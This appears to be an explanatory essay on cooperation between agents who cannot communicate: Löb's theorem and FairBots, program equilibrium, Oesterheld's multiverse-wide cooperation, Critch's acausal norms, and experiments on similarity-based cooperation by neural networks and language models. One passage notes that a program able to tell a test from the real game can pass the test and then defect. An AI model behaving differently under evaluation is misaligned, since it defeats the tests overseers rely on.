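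This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* while designing agents that approve the construction of very similar agents. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems. An agent could therefore trust a successor with weaker axioms, and that successor could trust one with still weaker axioms, but each generation could prove less than the one before.

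Two FairBots avoid the obstacle because they don't need to trust each other's proofs in general. They need □x → x only when x is "we both cooperate", and it holds in that case because both programs cooperate if they find a proof of x. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a statement like "this bridge is safe", because proving it doesn't affect the bridge.

A trader could therefore split her problem in two. If she can see her partner's decision rule, she may be able to prove that it will pursue her goal if she pursues its goal. She probably can't prove that its plans for her goal will succeed, because she would have to prove that its reasoning is sound. But she can predict their success from its competence, as the passenger does with his driver.

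Researchers have looked for ways around the obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that a naive form of self-trust can lead an agent to put off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button someday. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button that day, and nobody ever does.

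*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduces Paul Christiano's approach, which replaces proofs with probabilities. Löb's theorem fails in such systems, and so does the argument that two FairBots cooperate. The post *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* offers a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma that might replace Löb's theorem, though its author later stood by only "some of the core intuitions".

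An agent in contact with a stronger reasoner could also ask it for a proof, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes requiring a self-modifying system to attach proofs to its changes. But a partner in another region can't send the weaker agent anything to check.

### Reading code without proofs

Programs that compete in practice rely on methods that need less computation. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan recalls a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that could read each other's code. Many entrants cooperated with any program whose code contained a phrase meaning "I will cooperate with you". He doubts that this makes sense on reflection, but thinks such tricks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do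 much computing. However, a program that defects can include the phrase too.

Language models can read code less crudely. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they write programs that receive each other's code, analyze it and adapt their strategies to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model to interpret the opponent's code, so that a program can respond to what the code does without a formal proof. This avoids an impossibly long search but gives up FairBot's guarantee, because an opponent can exploit any misreading of its code.

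### A partner whose code is out of reach

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a probability for every possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. In their simulations, programs that earned more became more common.

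When programs required 80 percent confidence, and the information came from how similarly programs behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 percent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, but when they required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency. These figures come from eight simple programs that Duclaux and colleagues selected, and they depend on how some unsolved matches turn out. If those matches go the other way, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

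Their theorem about undetectable changes is more general. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that makes a different move but looks the same to the other player. Then if each player settles on a single program and neither gains by switching, the outcome must be an equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program without seeing its code doesn't help if the program can tell a test from the real game, since it can pass the test and then defect.

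Two agents in separate regions are at the bottom of this scale. Neither can see the other's code, so either could replace a FairBot with an unconditional defector without the other noticing. But the theorem assumes that when one player switches programs, the other's program stays the same. A psychological twin who considers switching has reason to think her twin will switch too, so the theorem doesn't rule out cooperation between twins, who don't need a proof to cooperate.

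## Cooperating with many partners known only in outline

Few agents have a psychological twin, but a large enough universe may contain many agents who reason somewhat alike. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that an agent could cooperate with all of them at once without a detailed model of any of them.

### Many weak links

He begins with a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people get the same letter and must reply without consulting each other. A cooperator adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and a defector adds $5 to her own. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. Cooperating costs a player $5, but if her cooperating raises each of the others' chance of cooperating by *r*, she gains 38*r* on average. Because each act of cooperation helps nineteen people, she needs a responsiveness of only about 0.13 to break even.

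Oesterheld thinks we probably live in a universe or multiverse so large that many such agents exist beyond our reach. One of them might care only about reducing suffering and live where there is hardly any left. More effort against suffering there would gain her 1 unit, while the same effort spent on art or science would gain 100 units for agents elsewhere who value those things. An art lover in another region may be surrounded by both art and suffering. Both do better if each works for the other's cause, and neither has to know that this particular partner exists. Even if 99.99 percent of agents decide in ways unrelated to hers, a billion others might remain. If her cooperation makes each of these 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators.

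But some of those ten million will share her goal, and when they cooperate, her goal loses their regions. Suppose there are a million other time-lovers and a million space-lovers, and each region is again worth 1 if its owner pursues her own goal and 2 to the other side if she pursues theirs. If her cooperation raises everyone else's chance of cooperating by one percentage point, 10,000 more space-lovers serve her goal, which gains 20,000. Another 10,000 time-lovers stop serving it, which loses 10,000, and she gives up 1 in her own region. The net gain is 9,999. If the other time-lovers were three times as responsive as the space-lovers, her goal would lose 30,000 and gain only 20,000.

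In a trade between two agents she would have needed a responsiveness of ½. Here 0.01 is enough, but the space-lovers must be at least about half as responsive as the time-lovers. An agent whose choice is linked only to those of near-copies with the same goal has no reason to cooperate. Oesterheld replies to this objection that decision theory and goals are largely independent, since an agent can reason evidentially in pursuit of any goal. Even sadists whose payoff is time with a victim would do best by cooperating with each other. That makes links between agents with different goals plausible, but it doesn't show how strong they are compared with links between agents who want the same thing.

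The 1 and the 2 in this calculation depend on what distant agents want and can produce, so an outcome-level prediction can supply them. The percentage has to come from how similar those agents' reasoning is to hers.

### Guessing what strangers want

Oesterheld sees two ways to estimate the values of agents nobody has met. One is to study humans, especially those who accept this kind of reasoning, and treat them as a sample, though they all come from one planet. The other is to study the processes that shape values, such as biological and cultural evolution, and work out what values they would tend to produce elsewhere.

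A distant helper needs to know only what agents want for places far away from them, because it can't affect what happens near them. For example, many people who want cannabis to be legal would be annoyed if their own daughter smoked it regularly, but the helper can't affect the daughter, so it can ignore that preference. Some agents want nothing for distant places. Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, who can't exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could help them.

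Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators pursue the same weighted sum of their goals. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using a weighted sum. It assumes that the parties' preferences and the compromise all follow the usual axioms of expected utility, and that the compromise rates one prospect at least as highly as another whenever every party does. The compromise must then be a weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Oesterheld wants them to give each party the same expected gain, because a millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes equal weight would give up half her resources for little in return. He admits that this rule still requires a way to compare gains between agents.

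When partners maximize a common sum of their values, opposing wishes cancel out. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that charities for and against gun control could each withdraw some of their money and spend it on something both support. A cooperator who doesn't know which side of some distant dispute is larger can likewise stay out of it.

Errors in the estimates don't fully cancel across many partners. Suppose a cooperator tries to help a hundred kinds of agent and has a 60 percent chance of being right about what each one wants. If her errors are independent, she will almost always help between 45 and 75 of them. If all her guesses rest on one assumption, such as that evolved creatures value happiness, she has a 60 percent chance of helping all hundred and a 40 percent chance of helping none. The average is 60 either way. Spreading her help over many partners can make the result more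 certain, but it does not recover the value lost to errors. If space-lovers are also right only 60 percent of the time about what time-lovers want, their help is worth 1.2 on average instead of 2, barely more than the 1 that each cooperator gives up, and at 50 percent the gain disappears.

This assumes that a wrong guess helps nobody, but whether that is true depends on how values are distributed. If values vary gradually, a helper who misses one group will probably benefit groups with similar values. If they form small, separate clusters, a near miss may produce something that no one wants. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile in this way. A mind that had learned all of them except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single excellent experience, repeated forever. Oesterheld replies that such a future would still be far better than one full of suffering, although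 he suspects that his own priorities influence this judgment.

Errors in estimating other people's values do compound when they favor our own. Oesterheld thinks that we should often serve what people would want if they were better informed, as when a thirsty woman asks for a drink that she doesn't know is poisoned. But this makes it easy to conclude that others would agree with us if they thought harder. He is tempted to believe that environmentalists would favor intervening in nature if they learned how much wild animals suffer. They might equally decide that he would want nature left alone if he had spent more time admiring it. Someone who biases her estimate towards her own values has evidence that similar reasoners are biasing theirs in the same way, so adding more partners doesn't average the bias away.

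### From trades to norms

Critch's 2023 essay *Acausal normalcy* focuses even less on individual partners. Critch argues that a civilization should ask what the whole collection of distant civilizations would value and produce that, because many of them would then have reason to reward it. In the usual story of acausal trade, two civilizations simulate each other, and one makes beautiful paperclips, which few others are likely to want, in return for the other giving some animals happy lives. Critch objects that reasoning takes far fewer resources than simulation and that looking for one partner at a time is inefficient.

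He also thinks shared norms matter more than trades. Civilizations can agree not to impose certain harms, or refuse certain kinds of exchange. His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems a more important rule than "follow this season's fashions", and he suggests this is because the first protects a boundary. By the same norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth.

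Critch sees moral philosophy as already a rough attempt to find such norms. An agent reflects on whether reflective agents would support a norm, and supports it if they would. He compares this apparently circular reasoning to Payor's lemma, where a proof of a few lines resolves a similar circularity. The comparison shows that such reasoning can reach a conclusion, but not which norms it would support, and the essay only sketches an argument for boundaries. Critch notes that humans often break widely shared norms, and he doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

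A later commenter compared the idea to using the concepts of "government", "culture", "society" and "economy" to predict roughly what people will do without simulating each person. Similarly, a coarse model of all civilizations might give most of the information that a full simulation of each would. A skeptic doubted that such patterns exist across all possible worlds and thought that trade with arbitrary partners would need accurate simulations. The first commenter conceded that some of the best arguments for useful abstractions come from the physics of our own universe.

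Even if the comparison holds, an economist's model mostly helps with only part of the problem. It can forecast what a population will buy partly because no single buyer's choice makes much difference, whereas a cooperator needs her choice to matter, at least as evidence of what others will choose. Another reader of Critch's essay pointed out that one purpose of the nested simulations was to link decisions that would otherwise be unrelated. Reasoning about what most civilizations value gives them something to agree on, but they need some other reason to think that their decisions to honor it are linked.

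### Agents who see how alike they are

In the model of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, that link comes from a noisy measure of how much the two players' policies differ, which each policy receives as input. If each policy cooperates whenever the measure is at or below a threshold, and the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium with the payoffs used here. If both choose ½, each cooperates half the time and averages a payoff of 1.5, so similar agents may still settle for less than full cooperation.

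The people choosing the policies don't need evidential reasoning, because changing one policy changes the number that the other policy receives. Distant agents get no such signal and have to estimate their similarity themselves.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and their coauthors also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Each network chose a function instead of a single move, and its payoff depended on how close the two functions were to one representing cooperation and one representing defection. Full mutual cooperation gave each side −1 and full mutual defection −5. The networks then took turns learning the best response to each other. In all 26 runs from random starting points, they ended near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy of cooperating with similar opponents helps only against an opponent that already has one, so a learner that starts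 without such a policy is unlikely to find it.

The team then pretrained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of 28 pairs of these networks, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining, then unlearned some of that cooperation while adapting to each other. The team warns that practice against random opponents may not prepare a network for one that has learned to exploit it.

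Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models similarity scores as they played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without any mention of similarity, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at a score of 0 percent and were always cooperating by a score between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and not at all above that.

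Kundu and colleagues explain the main pattern with a new kind of equilibrium. A player who considers changing strategy assumes the other will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep its current strategy. Mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium in their Prisoner's Dilemma once *b* exceeds ½, which is also the level of responsiveness the payoffs here require.

The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated it as noise. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. In another test, the models rated each other's similarity from their answers and explanations to very hard exam questions, and gave high ratings although their answers often differed. When the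 score measured how often the answers agreed, the models almost always defected and their average payoff was 1.02. With their own ratings it was 1.62, where full cooperation would have given 2. The payoff rose only because their partners were making similar judgments, and an agent that overrates its similarity to an exploiter loses points by cooperating.

### When the partners are far more capable

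A human thinking about distant partners has to judge how similar they are to her without any score, and many of them may be much better reasoners. Her decision may still be evidence about theirs. A schoolchild like Hofstadter's, who does a division correctly, also knows what the most powerful computer will answer. If "cooperate" is the correct answer to a question that both can understand, the child's answer is evidence about the computer's.

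Suppose that cooperating and defecting are equally likely to be correct. The human finds the correct answer with probability *h*, the stronger reasoner finds it with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. Then the responsiveness is

(2*h* − 1)(2*s* − 1).

If *s* is 0.99 and *h* is 0.9, this is about 0.78. If *h* is 0.6, it is about 0.20, which is too low for a trade between two agents with the payoffs used here. The link is weak in the second case because the human is unreliable, and improving the stronger reasoner hardly changes it.

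Even this may overstate the link. Oesterheld notes that someone who knows a sprinkler watered the lawn learns nothing about rain from the wet grass. Similarly, a human who already thinks an argument for cooperating is 60 percent likely to be sound may learn little more about its soundness by acting on it.

The two may also be answering different questions. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, says that similarity matters only in whatever bears on the decision, such as the payoffs each side expects. The color of a button is irrelevant, but a large difference in power probably matters because it changes what each side can gain. Oesterheld imagines a civilization of mathematicians who want only new theorems and are so good at finding them that we could hardly prove any they wouldn't prove themselves.

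He argues that the strong may have reason to help the weak anyway, because a cooperator can be helped by agents other than the ones she helps. Suppose people stand in a long line, and each can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person before them. If they reason alike and don't know their places in line, each should give, since giving is evidence that the person before them gives too. A civilization that meets a primitive one might likewise spare it, since doing so is evidence that stronger civilizations spare those below them.

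This fails if people know their places in line. The first person has nobody to receive from, so they keep the $2. The second can work this out and does the same, as does everyone after them. The agents could avoid this by committing to give before they learned their places, or by always acting as they would have committed to act. Otherwise, an agent that knows it is the strongest has no reason of this kind to help anyone. The skeptic who doubted Critch's thesis made the related point that people on Earth respect boundaries largely because those whose boundaries they cross can fight back.

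A stronger reasoner may also fail to cooperate because it knows too much about the other players. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player about to mail her reply in the twenty-person game meets a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice now gives her almost no evidence about theirs, so she defects, and the others defect after hearing similar news. An agent that can predict typical weaker agents on its own is in the same position. Like her, it could avoid this outcome by committing to cooperate before learning what the others will do.

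There is little evidence about how better reasoners decide. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable language models tend to look more favorably on evidential decision theory. Philosophers seem to show the opposite trend, since Oesterheld cites a survey in which decision theory specialists were especially likely to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neither group is close to the kind of reasoner in question. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a piece titled "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?" in its *Overview* of work on the subject, but says the subject is not one of its current priorities.

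Strong agents could also leave humans out if their choices are linked mainly to one another's, because an agent gains more by helping those whose choices are more closely linked to its own. Oesterheld expects two AIs built around the same decision theory to be more closely linked than two humans, but he leaves open how far cooperators would form clusters in this way.

His practical advice partly avoids the gap. Humans know little about distant values, but their descendants will be smarter and better at working out how to help other cooperators. He therefore thinks it is important to make sure that those descendants, including any superintelligent AIs, reason correctly about such cooperation. Someone who follows this advice makes an outcome-level prediction that her successors will find good ways to help distant agents, without knowing whom they will help or how. As with the drive to the airport,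 she has to be right about what her successors want.
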